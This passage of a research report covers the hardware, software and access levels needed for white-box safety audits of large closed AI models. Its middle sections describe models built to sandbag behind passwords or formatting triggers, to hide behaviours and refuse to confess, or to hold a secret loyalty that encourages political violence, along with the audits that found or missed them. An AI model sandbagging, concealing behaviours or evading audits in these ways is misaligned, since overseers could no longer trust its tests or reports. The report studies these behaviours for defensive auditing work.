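# Compute and Tools for White-Box AI Safety Research in Secure Facilities

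## What white-box research is and why it would happen in a secure facility

White-box research studies an AI model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make it up, and the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Safety researchers use it to look for things the model's text may not reveal, such as hidden abilities or deception. Anyone with enough hardware can do this research on a model whose weights are public. The developers of the leading closed models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their weights private because anyone who obtains the weights has a copy of the model.

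Suppose a researcher wants to look inside one of these closed models. The developer will not release the weights but offers to let the researcher work on the model in a secure facility, a guarded building or room with no internet connection, where everything is checked before it leaves. Besides guards and locks, the facility needs GPUs (the processors that run AI models), software, storage and data. The quantities depend on what the researcher plans to do and how large the model is.

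### The numbers inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might split into "com", "put" and "ation". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list and information from earlier tokens to compute new values, which it adds to the numbers in the list. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next.

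Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model's layers use to compute their outputs. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the numbers the model computes for one particular input. They differ from text to text and are lost unless code saves them. A model with 61 layers and a width of 7,168 produces about 437,000 activations per token, counting only each layer's final output.

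A gradient measures how much a chosen output, or a score computed from it, would change if each weight or input changed slightly. The score is often the loss, a single number for how wrong the output is. Computing a gradient means running the model forwards and then working back through every layer, which takes more arithmetic and much more memory than running it forwards alone. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Researchers also use them to trace which part of an input, or of the model, produced an answer.

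The largest open models use a design called mixture of experts. Most of their layers contain many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts, of which the router picks 8, plus one shared expert that handles every token. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, but all 671 billion must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

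Developers have since pushed this further. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that a model using one expert in 48 reached the same loss as a model using one in 8 with 1.69 times less computation. That is a good trade for a company with millions of users, since all their requests share the same memory. A facility with a dozen researchers benefits much less, because it still has to hold every expert in memory and most of the hardware will sit idle most of the time.

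### Levels of access

Outsiders rarely get to touch any of these numbers on a closed model. To describe what they do get, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, defined three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access. Evaluators send inputs and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning and the outputs of versions without safety training.
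- AL2 is grey-box access. It adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities of the tokens the model might have written, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data.
- AL3 is white-box access: activations and gradients in full, and fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluators care to define.

Each level also provides more information about the model. AL3 allows more than 20 working days of access, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations. In recent practice, outside evaluators have had less time, such as one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

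Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They call AL3 experimental and wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Most public knowledge of what this work requires therefore comes from open models and from developers' own staff.

The boundaries between levels of access are a little loose. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) counts fine-tuning as more than grey-box access. It also distinguishes full white-box access, with which an auditor could copy the weights, from "de facto" white-box access, with which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy it. A secure facility is meant to combine the freedom of full access with the protection of de facto access. Researchers can read and change the weights directly, but the building stops them from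 carrying a copy away.

Casper and colleagues add a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and results of internal tests. Access to the weights can't replace it. It helps auditors find problems at their source, for example by searching a training set for harmful material. It also saves time, because fine-tuning a large model takes code and settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months getting right, and an auditor without them has to start again. A secure facility should therefore have the developer's code and, for some questions, the training data.

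### Where the idea came from

Bucknall and Trager, then at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked in 2023 what access safety researchers needed. They reviewed 66 papers, interviewed 12 researchers, and sorted the needs into five kinds: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information or related models to compare. Of the 25 papers on interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), none relied solely on a commercial interface. They used open models, models built by the researchers' own organisation, or, in two cases, both. Seven interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access often decided which projects they could take on.

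Seven of the twelve also brought up abilities that appear only in the largest models. One said that open models of the time struggled with the simple task of letting x and y stand for words, and doubted the value of studying how a model does something it can barely do. This argument for having the largest models in secure facilities has since weakened. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight release yet when its weights came out on 26 July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts its benchmark scores close to those of the best closed models at the time. Researchers can now do much of the research that needs a highly capable model without a secure facility or permission. But studying an open model cannot settle a question about a specific closed model, such as whether the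 version a company is about to release is hiding an ability.

Bucknall and Trager recommended remote interfaces built for research. Casper and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could also host auditors on their own premises, in a secure research environment with unrestricted white-box access, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and Oxford, argued for using secure rooms like those used in intelligence work. They began with two leaks. A 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of a firm that had received it, and Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public message board a week after its announcement. Neither leak involved an audit, as they acknowledged, but an auditor with a copy of the weights would pose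 much the same risk.

Volkov and colleagues proposed using a SCIF, the guarded and shielded room in which intelligence agencies handle secret material. Visitors hand over their phones at the door, work freely inside, and take no paper or drives in or out. The only hardware requirement they gave was that the rooms contain, or connect to, enough computing power to audit state-of-the-art models. They left the cost and the loss of productivity to later work, but thought productivity might fall by anything from 20% to a factor of ten.

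Later calls for this sort of arrangement have been more official in tone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors have "deep, secure access" to non-public information, with some of the work done on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on the risks. The resulting paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), adopts the three access levels and rates each kind of access against each kind of risk. It rates reading a model's internals "high" for risk of theft. Permission to change them is the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safety training. The paper recommends controls including environments that allow no export of data, logs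 of every session, and background checks. It calls its ratings indicative. Google, one of the companies that would grant the access, supported the project.

How strong the protection has to be depends on who might attack. The usual yardstick is a scale of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Each level names the attackers that a site could probably stop:

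- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals who make opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5 stops those agencies' top-priority operations, and a draft standard for it would confine the systems that touch the weights to an innermost network zone.

A visiting researcher working on a system that holds the model weights is a potential insider threat, so a facility below security level 3 would hardly be worth building.

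### The reference model

Hardware estimates require a specific model size, and closed developers do not publish the sizes of their models. The worked examples below all use one reference model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token, 61 layers, a width of 7,168, and 15 trillion tokens of training data. These are rounded figures for Kimi K2. The Kimi Team reports 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens.

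This shape is common. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* lists the same dimensions as K2, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, gives 33 billion active parameters out of 688 billion. It is no longer the largest shape among open models, according to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
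| Reference model | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 61 | 7,168 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 61 | 7,168 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 61 | 7,168 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 7,168 |

A model the size of Kimi K3 needs 2.8 times as much memory for its weights as the reference model and about 3.3 times as much arithmetic per token. The leading closed models may well be that large or larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated their sizes by asking them obscure factual questions. Li reasoned that a model cannot work out such facts and has to store them in its weights. Li calibrated the method on 93 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, and concluded that several closed models are plausibly larger than any open model of the time. The estimates are accurate only to within a factor of about three in either direction.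 The reference model is therefore probably smaller than the leading closed models, by an unknown amount.

### Two counting rules and a speed

Running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6: the same 2 to run forwards, and roughly 4 to work back through the layers and compute the gradients. For the reference model that comes to 64 billion operations for each token it processes, and for the whole of its training

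6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

For DeepSeek-V3, the training rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is reasonably close to the 2.9 × 10²⁴ from the more detailed formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025).

We convert operations into time by assuming that one Nvidia H100, a GPU with 80 GB of memory, performs 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers. At this speed, the reference model can process a billion tokens in about 44 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour). Training the model from scratch would take 2 million GPU-hours, or about three and a half years on 64 GPUs, so a facility of that size can study a finished model but cannot train another one like it.

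Even well-tuned training runs tend to fall short of 400 trillion operations per second per GPU. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 in 55 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. By the 6-operation rule, each GPU averaged about 340 trillion operations per second.

Research is often far slower than that. When a model writes a single text, the GPUs have to fetch all the active weights from memory for each token. An H100 fetches about 3.3 terabytes per second. With two bytes and two operations per weight, this limits the GPU to about 3.3 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of the assumed speed. Processing many texts at once closes most of the gap, but that isn't possible in an experiment that steps through one conversation. Hooks, the small pieces of code that copy or change activations as the model runs, add further delays.

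Long texts also take more computation than the 2-operation rule predicts, because the rule leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. This work grows with the length of the text. The Kimi Team calculated that doubling K2's attention heads, the parallel units that do this work, would raise the arithmetic by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. Attention therefore already accounts for most of the computation at that length, and the rule's estimate is several times too low. On texts of a few thousand tokens the error is small. GPU-hours calculated from these rules are minimums, and the true figure can be many times higher for long conversations or text written one token at a time.

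## Deciding which questions need access to a model's internals

Many safety questions don't require access to a model's internals, so researchers should first work out the least access needed to answer their question. The best-known argument for white-box access dates from 2024. Most of the experiments that test it came out between December 2025 and November 2026, and they support only part of it.

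### The 2024 argument

When Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access, outside auditors of the leading closed models had only that, as far as the public knew. Their main objection was that finding an input that makes a model misbehave shows that a problem exists, but finding none shows much less, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

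They argued that access to the internals would help in several ways, one of which is that gradients make attacks more efficient. An auditor looking for text that gets past a model's safeguards can use gradients to estimate which changes to the text would help most, while a black-box auditor has to rely on trial and error. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of gradient search on an open model and reusing the resulting text on the closed ones.

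Activations can show what information a model has available. Casper and colleagues gave the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. The auditor could train a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier can tell them apart, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. With a capable model, though, the probe would most likely succeed, and the auditor still wouldn't know whether the answers depend on the user's politics.

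Fine-tuning, finally, can bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed, sometimes with only a few examples.

Casper and colleagues matched each technique to the access it needs. Test sets and hand-written attacks need only queries. Some automated attacks also need token probabilities. Gradient-based attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning need at least "de facto" white-box access, which allows everything except copying the weights. A facility can therefore prevent copying without ruling out any of the research techniques on their list.

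The paper is a survey, and some of its strongest evidence on attacks comes from image models, where gradients are easier to use than with language models. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that black-box attacks on language models were competitive. Later researchers gave auditors different levels of access to the same faulty models and counted who found the fault, which Casper and colleagues had not done.

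### Finding out what a model can really do

Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. It is a natural case for white-box access because the auditor cannot trust the model's outputs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied sandbagging through a game between two teams of three or four people (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The red team prepared five models and chose the tests, and the blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

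Two of the five models hid some of their abilities. The red team trained one, Cedar, from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Cedar imitated a Llama model with 8 billion parameters unless its input began with a password made of meaningless tokens. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces it worked normally. The remaining three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The third was the small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look bigger.

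In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and access to the weights, but could not train the models or use gradients. The team read transcripts, tried different prompts and ran probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models, although the rules rewarded extreme confidence and the team probably exaggerated. It concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

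The team couldn't distinguish Cedar from a genuinely weaker model by reading its transcripts, because it made the same kinds of mistakes. Changing the prompt didn't help either, because some harmless models improved more than Cedar did.

The probes did better. To train them, the blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true or false statements, and fitted a classifier to the difference in activations. The scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests. But double negatives also raised the scores of a harmless model, and the probes did not work on Oak at all. The team had no good way to separate the real signal from the false alarms, so it mostly set the probes aside. The activations did contain evidence that the transcripts lacked, as Casper and colleagues would have predicted, but only for one of the two sandbagging models.

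In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test it tried, the team trained the model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving one of the problems, then kept the version that scored best. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly identified it. The final count was still only two out of five, partly because the team dropped its correct suspicion of Oak. It had run out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

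One correct demonstration from the same test was enough to bring out the full performance of both sandbagging models. Sandbagging is harder to detect than to remove, because harmless models sometimes improved too, and one gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. An auditor trying to detect sandbagging has to decide whether such a gain comes from a concealed ability or from learning to do the test better. The score after training is usable either way if the auditor only wants to know what the model can do, and a developer choosing safeguards for a dangerous ability mainly needs that score. Detection still matters for other decisions, since a model that sandbags on purpose is worrying even if the ability it hides is harmless.

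The method that worked best in this game, training on a transcript and running the test again, didn't use the model's internals. It can be done through a remote fine-tuning interface, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access. The developer would probably have to switch off its training-data filters, because they are designed to catch demonstrations of dangerous tasks.

One demonstration may not always be enough. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a trained-in password may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of some goal. A model that recognised training might also perform well there and keep underperforming elsewhere. The effect can be narrow. Training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score, so an auditor needs a demonstration for each ability of interest, and there may be no one who can write one for open-ended research. One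 blue team's results on two sandbagging models, both made from the same Llama model, are also too few to estimate an error rate.

The first phase's time limit amounts to four people working for a week, about as long as outside evaluators have had with recent Claude models. More time might have been enough to catch Oak without any additional access.

### Searching for a behaviour nobody has described

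The blue team knew it was looking for sandbagging. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the search more open in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 made-up documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

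The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation, any of which could be right. With ordinary chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three black-box tools did much better:

| Tool, in addition to chat | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sends messages and system prompts | 35.5% |
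| Prefilling, scaffolded | The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | The model continues raw text, with no markers for user and assistant | 58.0% |

"Scaffolded" means a second model writes a varied set of prompts and runs them all, so the agent only has to read the results. Without scaffolding, the same tools were no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it.

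Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five white-box tools. Two used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features people can interpret. The other two translated activations into likely next words or into plain descriptions. On average, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the less effective training against confessing. They made little difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and with the more effective training they lowered success by nearly 4 points. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate, at 22.3% overall. The steered models often confessed to things they didn't do, and the agent followed these false leads.

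These numbers measure how well one agent used the tools, which may be quite different from how much information the activations hold. One of the models cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, which were an excellent clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor, human or AI, might have discovered the cheating.

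Text completion may also have led partly because of how the models were made. It reached 86.6% on one group of models trained on documents, and a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour is rather likely to produce another when asked to continue raw text. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and then made more resistant to confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a real closed model would resemble.

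AuditBench is therefore weak evidence against white-box research in general, but better evidence that auditors should first ask for a good black-box interface. All three of the best tools count as black-box because the auditor sees only text, but many public chat interfaces do not offer prefilling or raw text completion. They accept messages and add the user and assistant markers themselves. Someone with an ordinary subscription is therefore in the same position as the 35.5% auditor. A developer could provide the missing functions without revealing any activations, but an access agreement that promises only "black-box access" may well omit them.

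Researchers who have a model's weights and the right to train it can also teach it to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave about 600 versions of the same Llama model known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights that leaves the original ones fixed) to make every version describe its own. With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. They give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's advantage may be as small as one percentage point.

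The adapter produced descriptions of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses for the two models from the sandbagging game, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. This difference is useful evidence, but far from proof about a single model. The adapter works best on behaviours that a model acquired after the version used to train the adapter. For two behaviours already present in that version, the share of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. To use the method well on a closed model, a visiting researcher would also need an earlier version of that model and enough computing power to fine-tune hundreds of copies.

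### Rare triggers and training data

Some AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models whose bad behaviour is rare by design. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage political violence and other extreme acts, but only when the user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. The models did so about 70% of the time when these conditions were met, and at most 2.5% of the time when the politician was different or the user didn't hold such views.

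Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box techniques, including prefilling and raw text completion. The detection rate was zero when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, and still zero when the auditor knew which kind of user triggered it. Knowing the politician raised the best detection rate to 17%. Petri, an automated auditing agent, also failed to distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones unless it was given both the politician and the kind of user. The five techniques used only ten hand-written prompts each, without the scaffolding that helped so much in AuditBench, so a stronger black-box audit might find more. But without a hint, the auditor would still have to find the right input by chance, which is the problem Casper and colleagues described.

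One remedy is to test every plausible politician with every plausible trigger. Lamerton and Roger call an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive, but this may be too pessimistic. Testing 100 politicians with 100 triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. At 5,000 tokens each, that is a billion tokens, or about 44 GPU-hours on the reference model at the assumed speed. Even if writing one token at a time made it 20 times slower, 64 GPUs would finish in about 14 hours, not counting the models that conduct and grade the conversations. It is harder to make sure that the right politician and trigger are on the list.

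The poisoning was much easier to detect from the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. When a thirty-second was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating did. These samples are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. The check needs no access to the model, but it does need a developer willing to show its fine-tuning data, and an attacker can craft data that looks innocent. Auditors in an earlier game also had training data, among other things, when they uncovered a model's hidden objective.

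Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits can fail badly on narrow behaviours. They tested no white-box methods, so their results don't show whether access to the weights would have helped. They think white-box methods could work, because simple probes have detected other kinds of planted behaviour.

### Measuring a known property

An auditor's task is easier when the property has a name and a scale. Bias is an example. The standard black-box test changes the stated gender or race in a prompt and compares the answers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed the model's internal representation of gender instead. They first found a vector v that separates feminine from masculine text in the activations of one layer. For each test case they then replaced the activations h with

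h′ = h − p·u + λv,

where u is v scaled to length 1 and p measures how far h already leans in that direction, compared with neutral text. Subtracting p·u makes the case neutral. The number λ then moves it from masculine (−1) to feminine (+1) in steps of 0.2. The slope of the model's output against λ is its sensitivity to gender.

They applied this to four small models that judged whether loan applicants were bad credit risks. The table gives the bias in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated men as worse risks than women.

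| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Gender implied by first names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

The standard test found almost no bias in Llama 3.1, but steering revealed a good deal. Cyberey and colleagues then ran a better black-box test, which left gender out of the prompt and gave the applicants first names that belong almost exclusively to one sex. Its results came close to the steering results for Llama 3.1 and Ministral. White-box access was useful here because it showed that the standard test was missing bias, which the researchers could then demonstrate with ordinary queries that any outsider could repeat.

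Steering measurements can also depend on how the steering vector is constructed. In a mock-trial task with Saul-7B, a model built for legal text, two ways of constructing the vector for race gave sensitivities of 19.7 and 4.6. Both were positive, whereas two black-box tests of the same model gave opposite directions for the bias. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. No one knows their true bias, so agreement between methods is the best available check.

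Queries alone can answer nearly every question about a small enough model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in 24 models that predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions and do calculations, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. For two models without flaws, Liu and Yang also supplied the weights, which hardly improved GPT-6 Astra's description of what the models computed. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their outputs with the weights and 94.7% from queries alone. However, an auditor can vary 25 inputs systematically but can't do the same with everything a person might type into a chatbot. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed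 the check, mostly because the irregularity was real but very small.

More data can sometimes substitute for deeper access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this tradeoff by training many probes with different sizes, numbers of training queries, and levels of access to the model. More queries and larger probes helped much more than deeper access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups. This is unsurprising, since the quantity being estimated is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

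Access to the model's internals was decisive for telling whether a developer had passed on the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to another input. A probe that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however much data it had. With access to several hidden layers, the probe could check the answer against them. The experiment used about 1,500 tiny models built for the purpose, most of them to train the probe. Nobody could do this with models the size of the reference model.

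The experiment on lies used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 labelled replies and no activations, the average score was 0.90, almost as high as the 0.92 reached with only 100 replies and the activations of one layer near the output. Using all 3,000 replies with that layer gave 0.98, and further layers added very little except on one of the models. An interface that returned the activations of a single layer would therefore have been enough for most of this work.

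The probes scored well on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds, even probes with full access and all the data averaged 0.67. More access sometimes made them worse, perhaps because they learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor looking for another kind of lie needs examples of that kind more than access to additional layers.

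Goyal and colleagues use "compute" to mean the number of parameters in the auditor's probe, which leaves out the GPUs that run the audited model. Their lie-detection probes had 1,200 to 30,000 parameters, few enough to train on a laptop. The weights of the largest of the four audited models take up 144 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than one H100 can hold. Their finding that extra compute helps little with lie detection therefore applies only to the size of the probe, and is not a basis for deciding how many GPUs a facility needs.

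### Choosing the least access

It makes sense to start with whatever exposes the least of the model. If the auditor can describe the inputs that matter, ordinary queries may be enough. If the behaviour is unknown, raw text completion and the fine-tuning data are worth trying before the weights. If the question is how capable the model is, the auditor should ask for the right to fine-tune it. The auditor needs activations, gradients and weights when the question is about the model's internal computation, or when methods that need less access have failed and someone has a specific white-box method to try.

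The table lists the least access that has given useful results in the experiments above. For the last two questions, it instead lists the least access that the methods require. Several rows are based on a single experiment with models far smaller than the reference model.

| Question | Least access to the model | Data | Right to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Queries | Many realistic cases, including indirect cues such as names | None |
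| Did someone plant a rare harmful behaviour during fine-tuning? | None for a first check | The fine-tuning data | None |
| Does the model have a hidden behaviour of an unknown kind? | Raw text completion and prefilling | None | None, unless the auditor uses an introspection adapter |
| How well can the model do a given task? | Queries and a fine-tuning interface | At least one correct demonstration per task | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data |
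| Is a low test score deliberate? | Queries and a fine-tuning interface, plus activations for probes; still unreliable | Demonstrations, and a trusted weaker model for comparison | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data |
| Is a reply a lie of a known kind? | Activations from one layer | 100 to 3,000 labelled replies | None |
| Did the developer pass on the model's real answer? | Activations from several layers | About 100 queries to each of many similar models | None |
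| Do decisions depend on the model's internal representation of gender or race? | Reading and changing activations | Texts that express the concept to different degrees | None |
| Which inputs does a gradient search find that get past the safeguards? | Gradients | Examples of harmful requests | None |
| How does the model compute an answer? | Weights and activations in full | Texts to run through the model | None, though some methods train a second model on the activations |

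## Running a large model while recording and changing its activations

Probes and activation steering need less equipment than most white-box methods. The facility has to load the model, run text through it, copy some of the activations and sometimes change them, but it doesn't have to train anything larger than a probe. A model the size of the reference model still takes 8 to 32 GPUs, mainly because of the memory it occupies.

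### How much memory the model needs

GPU memory has to hold the weights, a cache for the text being processed, and some working space:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + working space.

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the reference model's weights take up 2,000 GB. Developers often round weights to 8 or 4 bits, which reduces this to 1,000 or 500 GB. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because small groups of weights share a scale factor that must also be stored, and because developers usually leave some layers at 16 bits. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, lists 594 GB for the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, which has the same shape as the reference model.

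The cache stores numbers that attention computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Kimi K2 and its successors store these numbers in compressed form. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* puts the reduction in cache size at about a factor of ten. The compressed cache has 576 numbers per token in each layer, or about 70 KB per token over 61 layers at 16 bits. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 9 GB, and a hundred conversations of 8,000 tokens each need 56 GB in total.

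Working space covers temporary results, buffers for communication between GPUs, and the software itself. The table is based on the assumption that working space takes up a tenth of each GPU's memory. It shows the smallest number of GPUs, in servers of eight, that leaves at least 50 GB for the cache. The H200 is a version of the H100 with 141 GB of memory.

| Precision | Weights | H100s needed | Left for cache | H200s needed | Left for cache |
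|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 32 | 304 GB | 24 | 1,046 GB |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 16 | 152 GB | 16 | 1,030 GB |
| 4 bits | 594 GB | 16 | 558 GB | 8 | 421 GB |

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which leaves too little for everything else once the 4-bit version is loaded. Newer GPUs make this easier. Moonshot AI's published set-up instructions for Kimi K2.6 list four Nvidia B300s as an alternative to eight H200s.

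The facility should plan to run each model at the precision that the developer deploys. Rounding the weights further would save money, but it produces a slightly different model, and an auditor who finds a problem in that model, or fails to find one, then has to show that the same is true of the original. The deployed precision may already be low. For example, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards, so the 4-bit version is the original.

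### Splitting the model across GPUs

Since no single GPU can hold the reference model, the software has to divide it. Large models usually need a combination of these methods:

- Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices inside every layer into slices and gives each GPU one slice. The GPUs add up their partial results, typically twice per layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or each group of GPUs, a run of consecutive layers. One group passes its activations on to the next.
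- Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs.
- Data parallelism runs several copies of the model, or of some of its parts, on different texts.

Tensor parallelism needs fast links because the GPUs have to exchange results in every layer. The vLLM team (2024), which develops a widely used open-source program for running language models, tested two ways of running a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 H100s. One sliced every layer across all 16 GPUs, and the other split the layers into two pipeline stages and sliced each layer across 8 GPUs. The pipeline version was 6.6 times faster when the servers lacked InfiniBand, a fast type of network, and about equally fast when they had it. A facility with a modest network can therefore still run a large model well, as long as it slices layers only within a server.

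Memory also affects the choice. With tensor parallelism, each GPU usually keeps a full copy of the compressed cache, because all the attention heads use the same cached values. Splitting each layer across four GPUs therefore raises the total cache for a 128,000-token text from 9 GB to 36 GB.

Dividing a model across GPUs makes hooks harder to write. On one GPU, a hook that runs after a layer receives the layer's whole output. In a divided model, the output of layer 5 may be on one machine and that of layer 50 on another. Inside a layer, each GPU has only some of the attention heads, so a hook there receives only part of the result until the GPUs have added up their results. Changing activations is harder still, because if a hook changes them on one GPU and not on the others, the GPUs go on computing with different numbers and the result is meaningless.

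*FlexModel* (2023) was an early package that handled communication between GPUs, so researchers could write hooks as if the model were on a single GPU. Recording and changing activations is harder in programs such as vLLM, which mix many users' tokens into one batch and discard activations as soon as the next layer has used them. These programs also save time by recording a sequence of GPU operations once (a "CUDA graph") and replaying it. Ordinary hooks are Python code, which doesn't run during the replay.

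### Reading and steering one request within a batch

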